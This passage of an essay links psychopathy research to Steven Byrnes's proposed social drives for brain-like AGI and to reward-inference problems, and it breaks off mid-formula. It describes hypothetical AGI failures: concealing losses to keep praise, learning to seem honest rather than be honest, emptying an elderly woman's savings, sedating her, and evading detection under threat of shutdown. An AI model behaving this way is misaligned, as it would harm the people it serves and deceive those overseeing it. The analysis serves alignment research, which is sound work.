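In 1996, the psychologists Dante Cicchetti and Fred Rogosch used the term equifinality for this problem in developmental psychopathology, the study of how mental disorders emerge as children grow up. Equifinality means that different causes lead to the same outcome. *Complexity and risk factor research in mental disorders* traces the idea to general systems theory, along with its opposite, multifinality, in which similar causes lead to different outcomes. Maltreatment is an example of multifinality, because most maltreated children never become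 callous.

The same article reports that between one third and two thirds of affected people, depending on the disorder, have no identifiable risk factor. If callousness is similar, many people Karpman would have classed as primary, because he could find no cause, may have one that nobody knows how to look for.

Equifinality also leaves open whether the different causes act through the same mechanism. *Sequelae of child maltreatment*, a synthesis of 148 meta-analyses, found that every form of maltreatment is related to anxiety, depression and similar problems. The different forms might share a mechanism, such as a general tendency to feel bad, or each might have its own. The synthesis favours a shared mechanism as the simpler explanation. The question is still open for callousness. Genes and a violent stepfather could both weaken a boy's response to other people's distress, or the violence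 could leave that response intact and change something else, such as how often he sees other people as a threat.

### A toy model

A simple model shows how several faults can lead to the same act. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. A person harms someone when

G + T > e × p × s × D

The left side is the pressure to do harm. G is what he gains from it, and T is how threatening he thinks the victim is. The right side is his restraint. D is the victim's distress, e (engagement) is how much notice he takes of her, p (recognition) is how accurately he identifies what she feels, and s is the strength of his emotional response. Engagement, recognition and response each run from 0 to 1. Because these three are multiplied together, restraint almost vanishes if any one of them is close to zero.

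Suppose an ordinary person has G = 3, T = 0, e = 0.8, p = 0.9 and s = 0.7, and the victim's distress is 10. The person's restraint is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 5.04, which is more than 3, so he does no harm. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time, and then the effect of two remedies.

| Fault | Pressure | Restraint | If e rises to 1 | If T falls to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
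| None | 3 | 5.04, no harm | No harm | No harm |
| Weak response (s = 0.2) | 3 | 1.44, harm | 1.80, harm | Harm |
| Low engagement (e = 0.2) | 3 | 1.26, harm | 6.30, no harm | Harm |
| Poor recognition (p = 0.2) | 3 | 1.12, harm | 1.40, harm | Harm |
| Perceived threat (T = 4) | 7 | 5.04, harm | 6.30, harm | No harm |

All four faults lead to harm, but some can be told apart by which remedy works. Full attention to the victim restrains only the person with low engagement, and removing the threat restrains only the person who felt threatened. Neither remedy distinguishes a weak response from poor recognition, but telling the person exactly what the victim feels would. This raises p to 1, which brings restraint to 5.6 in the person with poor recognition and only 1.6 in the person with a weak response.

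Two mild faults can together produce the same behaviour as one severe fault. Lowering e to 0.55 leaves restraint at about 3.5, and lowering s to 0.5 leaves it at 3.6, so neither change alone causes harm. Lowering both reduces restraint to about 2.5, and the person attacks. Someone who tested either component separately would find little wrong.

A remedy can also work without correcting the original fault. Suppose a man is unusual only in how badly he wants money (G = 6). He does harm at the usual level of engagement, but if someone persuades him to pay full attention, his restraint rises to 6.3 and he stops. An observer might wrongly conclude that inattention was the original fault.

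Ross is the standard case of a low s, the fault described by Blair's theory of a missing brake on violence. A high T could explain only part of Keith's behaviour. It could explain why he knocked his neighbour down when she threatened to call the police, but not why he emptied her savings account, when she was no threat to him. It also can't explain his shrug. If a high T were his only fault, he should feel sorry once the danger had passed. Keith needs at least one other fault, and the theories of the secondary route suggest different ones. Emotional numbing would lower s, and detaching himself from what is happening could lower e as well.

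A route is the history that produced a fault, and a component is the part that no longer works as it does in other people. Either genes or upbringing could alter any of the offender's five quantities (G, T, e, p and s), so there are ten possible histories with a single fault, before counting combinations.

### Feeling for someone on request

Researchers can test engagement directly by asking psychopathic people to empathise and seeing whether anything changes. Harma Meffert and her colleagues did this in 2013 with 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 control subjects. In a brain scanner, the participants watched short films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* quotes Meffert as saying that the participants were first told to watch as they would a favourite film. Later they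 watched while trying to feel what the people in the films felt. Finally, the researchers touched the participants in similar ways to find the brain regions that respond to the real experience.

When the offenders simply watched, those regions responded less than in the controls. When they tried to empathise, the difference shrank markedly.

Suppose that, in the toy model, the instruction raises e to 1 in everyone and the scanner measures the right-hand side of the inequality. The table gives the gap between controls and offenders under three assumptions about the offenders.

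| What is wrong with the offenders | Gap when watching | Gap when told to empathise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All have a weak response (s = 0.2) | 3.60 | 4.50 |
| All have low engagement (e = 0.2) | 3.78 | 0 |
| Half have each fault | 3.69 | 2.25 |

If a weak response were the whole problem, the instruction to empathise should have widened the gap between the psychopathic offenders and the controls, because the controls would have gained more from it. The gap shrank instead, which counts against the simplest version of the primary route. But it didn't close. This could mean that every offender has a slightly weak response and is also somewhat less likely to respond without prompting, or that some offenders have one fault and some have the other. Meffert's study treated the psychopathic offenders as a single group, so it can't show whether the calm ones differed from the anxious ones.

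Brain activity is also an indirect measure of feeling. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* accepts that the offenders seem able to take another person's emotional perspective when told to, but calls this reading somewhat speculative because the findings are purely neural. *Reply* (Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola, 2014) discusses data suggesting that autistic people's responses can likewise be fairly normal under instruction and abnormal without it. Autism does not generally make people callous, so a weak spontaneous response in the scanner can't be sufficient for callousness.

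Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, raised another doubt about Meffert's study, which was that offenders who try to empathise may only be thinking harder about what the other person must feel. They therefore asked 67 people on probation or parole in New Mexico to regulate their own emotions. The participants looked at 72 pictures, most of them unpleasant, and either responded naturally or tried to intensify or reduce what they felt.

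While watching naturally, the 15 people with PCL-R totals of 30 or more had weaker responses than the others in several brain regions involved in emotion. When they tried to intensify their feelings, no region responded less than in the others, and their brain activity was indistinguishable from that of low scorers who were simply watching. The effort itself might have produced some of this activity, so Shane and Groat compared these trials with those on which people tried to feel less, which also takes effort. Across the whole sample, the left insula and amygdala were still more active when people tried to feel more.

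The result is tentative. With only 15 high scorers, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The pictures included snakes and spiders as well as people crying, so someone could react strongly without caring about other people. The groups' ratings of their own feelings also did not differ reliably even when they were just watching, so the high scorers may not have been feeling less to begin with.

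Other experiments suggest that an instruction is not always enough. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 prisoners, 37 of whom had psychopathy scores of at least 30. The amygdala responded less in psychopathic men when they imagined another person in pain, and the researchers write in the subtitle that imagining this "does not evoke empathy". In *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing*, 100 female students looked at pictures of injuries while researchers recorded a brain wave associated with sustained attention to emotionally important stimuli. The more callous students had a weaker response when they imagined the injury happening to someone else, but not to themselves.

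Low engagement does not easily explain the students' results, since the instruction told them whom to think about. The results also count against a general inability to react to pain. The weakness seems to be in turning another person's pain into a feeling of one's own, which is close to what Blair originally proposed. But the students were not offenders, and few of them can have been severely callous.

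The fault may be narrower still, affecting only some emotions. PsyPost's *Psychopathy linked to fear-specific reductions in brain activity* describes an experiment in which offenders had to work out the emotion of a person in a picture whose face was hidden. Psychopathy was associated with weaker activity in two brain regions only when the emotion was fear, although the task explicitly required everyone to consider the other person. If this is right, s or p may need a separate value for each emotion.

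Studies by Meffert and by Shane and Groat show that some psychopathic people can respond more strongly than usual when asked to. The larger study by Decety and colleagues makes it unlikely that asking is enough for all of them.

### Noticing other people without being asked

Low engagement should also appear in tasks that have nothing to do with pain. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, tested 106 men in a high-security prison with a computer task. Each prisoner saw a figure in a room with dots on the walls and had to confirm how many dots he himself could see, ignoring the figure. When there are two dots and the figure faces only one, most people answer more slowly than when the figure can see both. Psychologists call this slowing altercentric interference, and many take it as a sign that people register what others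 see without meaning to.

When prisoners reported what they themselves saw, a figure's conflicting view slowed men with higher PCL-R scores less. Men who showed less of this interference also tended to have more assault charges. When prisoners instead reported what the figure saw, their own view interfered to the same extent whatever their score. Drayton and colleagues concluded that psychopathic men can take another person's perspective but are less inclined to do so automatically.

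Psychologists disagree about whether the task measures perspective-taking. Langton (2018), in *I Don't See It Your Way*, replaced the figure with photographs of people and then with a real person in the room. Observers were slower when the other person's view differed from their own, but the effect also appeared when a barrier blocked the other person's view of the dots. Perhaps people only follow the direction someone is facing. Gardner and Thorn, in *Submentalizing*, examined this attention-based explanation in four further experiments.

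*Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* cites contrary evidence from a study in which a human figure produced more interference than an arrow or a coloured block. Only the interference from the human figure correlated with participants' self-reported empathy.

If Langton is right, the prisoners with high scores were less easily distracted by where somebody was looking. That could still count as low engagement with other people, but it is very different from failing to consider what a victim feels. The task also involves no one who is suffering. Drayton and colleagues' finding is useful evidence that psychopathic men can differ from others before emotion is involved. It doesn't show that this difference causes callousness, since men who have never cared about other people may have less reason to pay attention to them.

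In *Differential associations between mentalizing dimensions and psychopathy subtypes*, Ünver (2025) surveyed 953 adults online in Turkish about mentalising, which means working out what people think and feel. The questionnaire has separate scales for motivation to mentalise, understanding others and understanding oneself, so wanting to understand people is measured separately from being able to. Ünver measured psychopathy with the Levenson scale.

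People with lower scores on the primary subscale were more motivated to mentalise (a correlation of −0.30) and said they understood others better (−0.24). Because the two tend to occur together, Ünver put all three mentalising scales into one analysis, with borderline personality traits, age, gender and other background factors. Motivation still predicted a lower primary score, but understanding others did not (p = 0.40). The coefficient for motivation was −0.35, which, judging by its standard error, appears to be the change in primary score for each point on the motivation scale. If so, a person one standard deviation more motivated than average would score about 1.7 points lower on the primary subscale, or a fifth of a standard deviation.

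This fits the idea that callous people have an ability they don't use, but the participants rated their own ability, and people who misjudge others may not know it. The motivation scale overlaps with what the primary subscale measures, so some correlation is almost inevitable. The study also doesn't compare the two variants. Primary scores correlated at 0.46 with borderline traits, which involve much distress, so Ünver's high scorers were not especially like Ross.

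Performance tests avoid the problem of self-rated ability. *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind reading ability* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which adults who described themselves as more callous were better at interpreting social situations. In the model, such people combine a high p with a low s or e. *Dissecting empathy* links difficulty taking other people's perspective to autistic traits instead. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared boys with psychopathic tendencies and autistic boys because both can appear uncaring.

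### Gain, loss and threat

The model takes a person's response to distress as given, but Blair's theory is about how children learn from bad outcomes. *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy* (Blair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2004) tested such learning with a game played by 19 psychopathic people and 21 others. On each turn, one of eight numbers appeared and the player chose whether to press a key. Pressing for four of the numbers won 1, 700, 1400 or 2000 points, and pressing for the other four lost the same amounts. Each number came up ten times, and players had to learn by trial and error which ones to leave alone.

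Both groups learned to press more reliably for larger rewards. The comparison players also became better at avoiding the numbers with larger penalties. The psychopathic players pressed for losing numbers more often overall, and the size of the penalty made little difference.

It is tempting to conclude that losses don't bother psychopathic people, but other faults could produce the same errors:

- A player may dislike losing but fail to connect the loss with the number that caused it. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, found this in rats that kept on responding despite punishment. The rats did not find the punishment less unpleasant or the reward more attractive.
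- A player may be so intent on winning that he overlooks the losses. In *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, 60 prisoners played a similar game for money. The psychopathic men made more errors than the others when they could both win and lose, but did just as well when their only aim was to avoid losing.
- A player may not be trying to maximise his points. If he enjoys pressing the key to see what happens, he will lose points without having any difficulty in learning.

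The experiment with 60 prisoners is hard to reconcile with any theory in which punishment has little effect on psychopathic people, because they should then have done badly in both conditions. *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* describes a computer model that reproduced offenders' performance by weakening the association between a signal and its punishment. This doesn't establish that a weakened association is the cause, because models with other faults might fit equally well.

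Blair and colleagues' result is also uncertain. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* used the same game and found that violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder tended to make more errors than non-offenders, whether or not they were psychopathic, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The size of the penalty had no reliable effect in any group. Poor learning from losses may therefore have more to do with persistent offending than with callousness.

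Evidence about threat also comes mainly from violent offenders in general. PsyPost's *Violent offenders more likely to perceive ambiguous faces as angry, study shows* reports that the men did not process fearful faces differently from other people, although a weak response to distress would predict a difference. They did tend to see anger in ambiguous expressions, which corresponds to a high T in the model. A man with this bias might hit someone he believed was about to hit him and still be capable of pity.

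Researchers have proposed several other single faults as the root of psychopathy. The older low-fear theory holds that psychopathic people don't learn from punishment because it doesn't frighten them. Newman and his colleagues argue that they focus so narrowly on their current goal that they miss other information, including a victim's distress. Theories of strong reward seeking hold that the prospect of money, sex or status outweighs restraint that may be normal. Other researchers propose impaired bodily regulation, because someone whose heart rate and arousal don't adjust normally may never feel the physical unease that other people feel when they see suffering.

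Each of these proposals could be right about some people, though they are often presented as rivals. In the model, narrow attention lowers e, strong reward seeking raises G, and poor bodily regulation lowers s. The model has no term for expected punishment, so it would need one to account for low fear.

### A broken ability or an unused one?

Psychologists call many of these differences deficits, which suggests that something is broken. Scientific American's *Empathy as a choice part 2* argues that empathy often depends on whether people want to engage with someone else's feelings, and that motivation may matter more than ability. Shane and Groat similarly distinguish ability from motivation. Most experiments show only that psychopathic people do not respond normally, not that they are unable to.

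Many tests of ability tell people what to do. *Rational, emotional, or both?* notes that people with psychopathic traits do about as well as others when a task explicitly demands that they take someone's perspective, and considerably worse when it doesn't. A researcher who used only the first kind of task would see no problem, while one who used only the second might conclude that the ability was missing. To tell whether people lack an ability or just don't use it spontaneously, a researcher has to measure the same response in the same people both without prompting and when they have a good reason to try.

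Even when a man is told to empathise, the results need careful interpretation. If he still responds weakly, he may be unable to empathise, or he may not have tried. Paying for correct answers would encourage effort in a test of emotion recognition, but a test of feeling has no correct answers to reward. If he responds strongly, he can do so for a few minutes under instruction. He may have used deliberate imagination, which is slower and easier to stop than most people's reaction to a scream.

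An ability can also become impaired through lack of use. Scientific American describes a theory of autism in which some children find other people less rewarding, so they get less practice at reading thoughts and feelings and eventually become worse at it. Similarly, Ross's weak response could have made him inattentive to distress and then poor at recognising it. A psychologist who tested him at 35 would find low values of s, e and p, but she couldn't tell from the scores which came first.

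The order matters for treatment. The University of Groningen (2013), where Meffert did her research, suggested that therapists might stop trying to increase patients' capacity for empathy and instead help them use the capacity they have. That could work for a man whose only fault is low engagement. If Ross's response has been weak since childhood, he could give his neighbour his full attention and still feel almost nothing. The university also said that researchers did not yet know whether psychopathic people can switch their empathy on and off to suit the situation. If they can, a therapist would still have to give Ross a reason to switch it on when he is alone with his neighbour and wants her money.

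## Social drives proposed for brain-like AGI and how each part could fail

Engineers who built a machine that learned as people do would have to decide how strongly it should respond to people's distress, a decision nobody made for Ross. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the research organisation Astera, studies what they should choose. He focuses on brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns as the human brain does, guided by a reward function its programmers write. A reward function is code that scores events as good or bad, and the machine learns to act in ways that get higher scores.

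Byrnes thinks the brain has a reward function too. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) separates the parts of the brain that learn during a person's life, including the cortex and amygdala, from the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose workings the genes specify. These two regions contain the innate drives, which make pain feel bad and food feel good to a hungry person. Some of these drives are social and make other people's feelings or opinions rewarding or unpleasant. Blair looked for the fault behind psychopathy in the amygdala. His account is compatible with Byrnes's if too little of the innate signal reaches the amygdala, a possibility Blair left open.

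### Why Byrnes expects callousness by default

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that researchers have built a powerful brain-like AGI. It pursues its reward without caring about people, and it lies and cheats whenever that helps. The researchers know this and ask him what reward function to write instead. They have little time, because he assumes the AGI needs only modest computing power and that other groups could build their own within a year or two. He thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction, and offers his ideas as a way to improve poor odds.

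He explains why such an AGI would be callous in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. A machine that can found companies or make scientific discoveries needs a way to find actions that work, such as searching for whatever best achieves a goal. If the goal is to make people happy, the search could settle on drugging them by force. A penalty for lying could teach the machine only to avoid getting caught.

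A machine can also find good actions by imitating people. Byrnes thinks that language models, the systems behind chatbots, get almost all their ability this way and pick up ordinary human restraint in the process. But they can imitate callous people too. *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (Crable, 2026) reports that Roshni Lulla, a psychology researcher at the University of Southern California, needed only a little prompting to make chatbots behave like sociopaths. Prompts to be very kind left them roughly neutral. *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found that further training on a narrow set of examples can make a model's behaviour resemble human antisocial conduct.

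Byrnes doesn't expect imitation alone to produce superintelligence. One reader objected that developers already rely increasingly on reward to train language models, and that a system that began by imitating people might keep human-like goals as it improved. Byrnes replied that the influence of imitation would fade as the system kept learning for itself, but no superintelligence exists yet to test either view.

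If Byrnes is right, a brain-like AGI would be callous by default, whereas callousness is the exception in humans. An engineer explaining a callous AGI would therefore have to ask which social drives were never built in, rather than what went wrong, as a psychologist asks about Ross.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes this. He argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special drive, because it follows from the way brains learn to predict reward. Someone who has learned to dread his own pain would also react to another person's, since the two situations are similar. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes answers that they aren't very similar, and that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, as when someone likes feta but not tofu. If the learner is never harmed when other people are in pain, he will learn to ignore their pain.

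Ross's case seems to support Byrnes, since Ross has presumably been hurt like anyone else and still doesn't mind hurting his neighbour. But some experiments suggest that people like Ross also respond weakly to threats against themselves. If so, he may never have felt much dread that he could extend to her.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes wants to give the AGI versions of two human drives. Sympathy Reward is pleasure at believing that someone else feels good, or displeasure at believing they feel bad. Approval Reward works the same way when the other person is thinking about you. An ordinary man who sees his neighbour enjoying the sunshine gets a little Sympathy Reward. If he mends her fence and she is pleased with him, he also gets Approval Reward.

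Both drives apply to people whom someone regards as friends or admires. According to *Social drives 1* (2025), the same brain circuit responds in the opposite way to enemies, making their suffering pleasant and picking a fight with them attractive. Byrnes would leave this response out of an AGI by permanently fixing the circuit's setting at "friend", but he is not sure that this would work. In his theory, the circuit briefly simulates what the other person feels, so an AGI that lacked spite might also fail to notice it in others.

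People can get Approval Reward just by imagining that someone admires them. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, and that the habit produces pride and a lasting self-image. Someone who takes pride in being honest has a reason to tell the truth even when nobody could catch him lying.

There is little evidence for this theory. Byrnes built it from neuroscience, computer science and everyday experience, and nobody has identified the cells that he thinks distinguish friends from enemies. When a reader suggested an experiment on stage fright, Byrnes replied that he could easily explain either result. His proposal is therefore better treated as a possible design for an AGI than as established psychology.

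### Three ingredients

Byrnes lists three things that an AGI would need before it could have these drives:

- **Labelled concepts of human feelings.** A learning system that watches people will probably form some internal representation of sadness, but the reward function can't use it until something marks it as sadness. Byrnes leans towards letting the AGI watch a great many videos, then searching inside it for these concepts and labelling them. The AGI could instead have human-like emotions and learn the concepts from its own case. He doubts that programmers could write the concepts by hand, because the AGI would still have to learn how each feeling looks and sounds.
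- **Use of those concepts when thinking about people.** The AGI has to notice people and consider what they feel. Byrnes would make attention to people rewarding in itself, and would use software that detects human faces and speech.
- **Reward triggered by those thoughts.** Videos could help to develop Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward requires live people who can judge the AGI. The programmers could choose whose approval counted.

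These correspond closely to recognition, engagement and strength of response in the toy model of the previous section.

Some evidence from humans suggests that rewards can create concern for others. USC Dornsife describes an experiment in which people came to care more about someone after that person's joy was linked to rewards for them. The effect lasted after the rewards stopped, which conflicts slightly with Byrnes's view that a desire soon fades without reward. The participants' own Sympathy Reward may have sustained their concern, in which case the effect of the same training might not last in an AGI without that drive.

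### What each fault would look like

Suppose a brain-like AGI manages the home and savings of Joan, an elderly woman who lives alone. Different faults in its social drives would harm her in different ways.

**It misreads her feelings.** The programmers may have labelled a concept "pleasure" when it actually tracks smiling. Joan smiles when she is embarrassed, so the AGI keeps embarrassing her. It may also assume that she likes whatever it likes, a mistake Byrnes attributes to people who pay little attention to others. Its concern is genuine but misdirected, and better information about Joan might not help while the label stays wrong.

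Labels that start out correct can also fail later. If the programmers keep training the AGI on new examples, it may eventually encounter or create situations in which the labels no longer match what the programmers intended. If they stop adding examples, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old labels no longer mean the same thing. Byrnes has no solution, though he tentatively prefers to keep adding examples.

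**It doesn't count her as a person.** The AGI may respond well to people it can see and hear, but know Joan only as an account number. It would then empty her account with no more concern for her than most people have for bacteria. Humans can make a similar error. *From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization* (Fiske, 2009) argues that people must recognise another mind before they can empathise with it. The AGI could also make the opposite mistake and care about objects such as teddy bears, in which case it might spend Joan's savings on their comfort.

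**Its response is too weak.** The AGI knows that Joan is frightened and finds this slightly unpleasant, but a larger reward outweighs it. This is the fault most like Ross's. Byrnes suspects that sociopaths have low physiological arousal (their bodies react little to events), and that arousal multiplies the strength of both social drives but not hunger. If so, Ross would care little about his neighbour's feelings or her opinion of him, but would want her money as much as anyone would.

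This part of the theory is easier to test. It predicts that calm, callous offenders will have weak bodily reactions to other people. This fits the startle results better than it fits the shock experiment by Schultz and colleagues, although neither directly measured a reaction to a real victim.

**It treats her as an enemy.** If the programmers let the friend-or-enemy setting change, the AGI might start to enjoy Joan's distress after she disputed a bill. Fixing the setting at "friend" would prevent this. Of these faults, this one most resembles the high perceived threat that may partly explain Keith's violence.

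**It has sympathy without approval.** The AGI wants Joan to feel good and doesn't care what she thinks of its methods, so it puts her on a heroin drip. Humans feel a weaker form of this temptation. Byrnes thinks Sympathy Reward alone would push people to slip antidepressants into unhappy friends' drinks, and that Approval Reward usually stops them. An AGI like this would respond strongly to Joan's distress, so a test that looked only for a weak response to distress would miss the danger.

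Weakening the AGI's sympathy would help, but if it were too weak, the AGI would neglect Joan. Byrnes reasons that some intermediate strength must be useful without overwhelming everything else, though he doesn't know what it is. Even with both drives, the AGI might gradually persuade Joan and everyone else that permanent sedation is normal. He thinks a far-sighted AGI that valued people's norms could notice this drift and stop, but he doesn't claim that it would.

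**It cares only about appearing good.** Suppose the AGI loses some of Joan's money and hides the loss. She keeps praising it, so it gets the same reward as if it had lost nothing. Byrnes expects an AGI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because Joan's immediate reaction depends on how it seems. Fear of exposure would stop restraining it as it became more capable, because it could find lies that nobody would detect, or even alter people's brains to make them admire it more.

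To avoid this, Byrnes wants the AGI to take pride in honesty itself. He compares two ways of becoming a proud wine expert. One person has friends who admire wine experts and wants them to admire him too. Another loves wine, comes to admire others who love it, and then takes pride in being like them. Byrnes hopes that an AGI with a built-in dislike of confusion could come to value truth in the second way. He bases the idea partly on his own temperament and admits that it sounds convoluted.

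### Learning to look away

An AGI could have all three ingredients working and still ignore suffering. Sympathy Reward makes Joan's distress unpleasant for the AGI, which can end the unpleasantness by helping her or by thinking about something else. Byrnes notes that people can also escape the feeling by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant, is hardly a person, or is really doing fine. He is puzzled about why people don't always do this.

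Part of his answer is Approval Reward, because people like to think of themselves as compassionate. Anxiety can also keep a person's attention on something painful, and people may have a separate drive to think about one another.

He compares the choice to finding rubbish in a park. Most people might pick up one piece, but if rubbish covers the ground, they go to another part of the park. Similarly, he expects a person who finds others' distress overwhelming to be more tempted to shut those people out. People at the other extreme aren't bothered in the first place, and they don't help either.

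A calculation with invented numbers gives the same pattern. Joan will be distressed for ten hours unless the AGI helps. Helping takes 6 units of effort and two hours, during which the AGI still feels her distress. Looking away ends the feeling at once but causes it 12 units of shame.

| Unpleasantness per hour | Cost of doing nothing | Cost of helping | Cost of looking away | What the AGI does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
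| 0.2 | 2 | 6.4 | 12 | Nothing |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 12 | Helps |
| 4 | 40 | 14 | 12 | Looks away |

The AGI doesn't help Joan in the first or last row. Strengthening its sympathy would correct the first case but not the last, where the programmers would have to weaken its sympathy or make looking away more shameful. With no Approval Reward, looking away would carry no penalty and the AGI would never help.

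Byrnes does not mention Kerig and Becker's theory of acquired callousness, but his account resembles it. In both, a person who is able to feel learns not to because feeling is painful. In Kerig and Becker's theory, Keith would have been escaping his own terror of his stepfather, whereas Byrnes's mechanism requires only someone else's suffering, so it could work in a child whom nobody had mistreated.

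A woman who commented on *Social drives 2* described something similar. She had been intensely emotional as a child and found empathy exhausting and miserable. As an adult she felt little for others, though she still cared greatly about their opinion of her. Byrnes found her explanation plausible but wondered why more people don't report it. Her account is one person's memory and doesn't show that the mechanism is common. It does suggest that someone can have little concern for others and still want their approval, so low arousal, which should weaken both, can't explain every case.

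Byrnes generally prefers to explain adult personality by the innate strength of people's drives, not by their childhoods. If Keith learned to look away, Byrnes would probably suspect he was born unusually sensitive. Kimonis's model also starts with a sensitive child, but she gives harsh parenting a much larger role.

### Perspective-taking and punishment

A 2022 essay drew advice about AI more directly from psychopathy research. It attributed primary psychopathy mainly to a failure to take other people's perspectives automatically, citing Drayton and colleagues' dot-counting task. It attributed secondary psychopathy mainly to poor learning from punishment, citing Blair and colleagues' number game.

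The advice followed from this division. To avoid the primary form, developers should train an AI to predict how each possible action would affect other people, use the prediction in every relevant decision, and make sure the AI can't skip this step. To avoid the secondary form, they should check that the AI learns from punishment as well as it does from reward.

But the essay equated the variants with the PCL-R's two factors, so its scheme would assign Ross and Keith the same two faults. It leaves out Keith's anxiety and the threat that may have made him callous. A developer who followed its advice would have no reason to check whether an AI saw people as enemies or had learned to look away from their suffering.

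Sorting people by anxiety also assigns the trouble with punishment to the other variant, because Newman and his colleagues found it in calm psychopathic men but not in anxious ones.

The two recommendations may still be useful if developers treat them as checks on two components and ignore the labels. But predicting that Joan will be frightened doesn't make an AI care, since swindlers constantly make such predictions without caring. The essay assumed that the AI would already treat her distress as something to avoid, and Byrnes is still trying to work out how to build an AI that does.

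Byrnes replied to the essay at the time, objecting to words such as "deficit" and "impaired", since someone who dislikes frightening films doesn't have a deficit in enjoying them. He suggested that psychopathic people may have ordinary mechanisms at unusually low settings.

On this view, most people take others' perspectives automatically because they have found it rewarding and practised it all their lives. If Ross finds it unrewarding, he practises less, and his weak social drives cause his performance on the dot task rather than result from it. Byrnes also proposed that low arousal makes some people seek excitement, which could explain impulsive behaviour and perhaps some cruelty.

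The idea of dials fits the evidence that psychopathy varies by degree. It also changes the advice, because if the fault were that other people's feelings carried too little reward, forcing an AI to consider those people would only treat a symptom. But Byrnes called his explanation speculation, and the dot task can't confirm it.

### Giving a machine something to lose

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and others at USC think an artificial agent needs a sense of its own vulnerability. Crable explains that developers usually teach AI to predict people's emotions and produce sympathetic responses, which human sociopaths can also learn to do without feeling anything. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that this kind of artificial empathy promotes sociopathic behaviour, and that artificial vulnerability is necessary to prevent it.

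Damasio and Kingson Man set out a design in 2019, and Damasio has since received an American patent for his idea. Programmers would define some internal variables as the machine's "integrity" or "health", and the machine would try to keep them in balance, which bad actions would upset and good ones would restore. If the AGI cheated Joan, for example, its own health would suffer.

Someone would still have to tell the machine which actions are bad. Jonas Kaplan, who works with Damasio and Lulla, points out that a system flexible enough to do useful things nobody anticipated can also do harmful ones. Crable notes that threatening an AI with shutdown could encourage it to avoid detection. A machine that valued its own health might have a similar incentive to hide whatever threatened it.

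Keith shows why vulnerability is not enough. He has a strong sense of danger to himself, and it seems to make him more violent rather than kinder. Damasio also says that the machine must act as if harm to others were happening to itself. But that requirement is a social drive much like Sympathy Reward, and vulnerability doesn't produce it unless Millidge is right that concern for others grows naturally out of concern for oneself.

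Christov-Moore and colleagues at USC think a machine must have feelings of its own to care about anyone else's, but the method Byrnes leans towards might not require them. That method is to find and label concepts that the AGI has formed by watching people. He hasn't ruled out, though, that an AGI would need feelings of its own to take pride in honesty.

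## How to find which part of an AGI's social drive is at fault

If the AGI that manages Joan's money empties her account, its programmers will want to repair the faulty part. Reading the reward function they wrote, which penalises her distress, may not reveal the fault, because the AGI acts on what it learned from that function. It may have learned to misread her face, to treat her as an account number rather than a person, or to care a little about her and a lot about money. Any of these could lead it to empty her account, so the programmers can't identify the fault from that act alone.

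Finding the faulty part of an AGI's social drive is a problem of identifiability, which is the question of whether the available observations fit only one underlying cause or fit several equally well. Computer scientists have worked out the mathematics for a closely related task called inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The same mathematics applies to what an AGI has come to want, as long as the observer can describe its wants as a list of rewards.

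### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

In a simplified model, Joan is either calm or distressed. Each day the AGI either takes some of her money, which leaves her distressed the next day, or takes nothing, which leaves her calm the next day. It takes money every day. To the AGI, a reward tomorrow is worth 0.9 times the same reward today, so its discount factor, γ, is 0.9.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions for which a given way of behaving is the best one. Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition for an agent that always takes action 1:

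(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i)) (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every state i and every other action a

R lists the reward in each state. P₁(i) and Pₐ(i) give the probability of each next state if the agent takes action 1 or action a in state i. P₁ contains those probabilities for action 1 from every starting state, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps taking action 1. The condition therefore requires action 1 to lead, on average, to at least as much discounted future reward as any other action.

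For Joan's AGI, this requires only that a day when she is distressed bring at least as much reward as a day when she is calm. An AGI that wants her money meets this requirement. So does one that enjoys her distress, because her distress and the stolen money always occur together. An AGI whose reward is always zero also meets it, because every action is then equally good.

Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Their rule produces a single reward function but gives no reason to think it is the true one.

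### A reward function that only looks kind

A reward function can even appear to protect Joan without making any difference to her. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to change an agent's rewards without changing its best course of action. The method, called potential-based shaping, gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the new reward is

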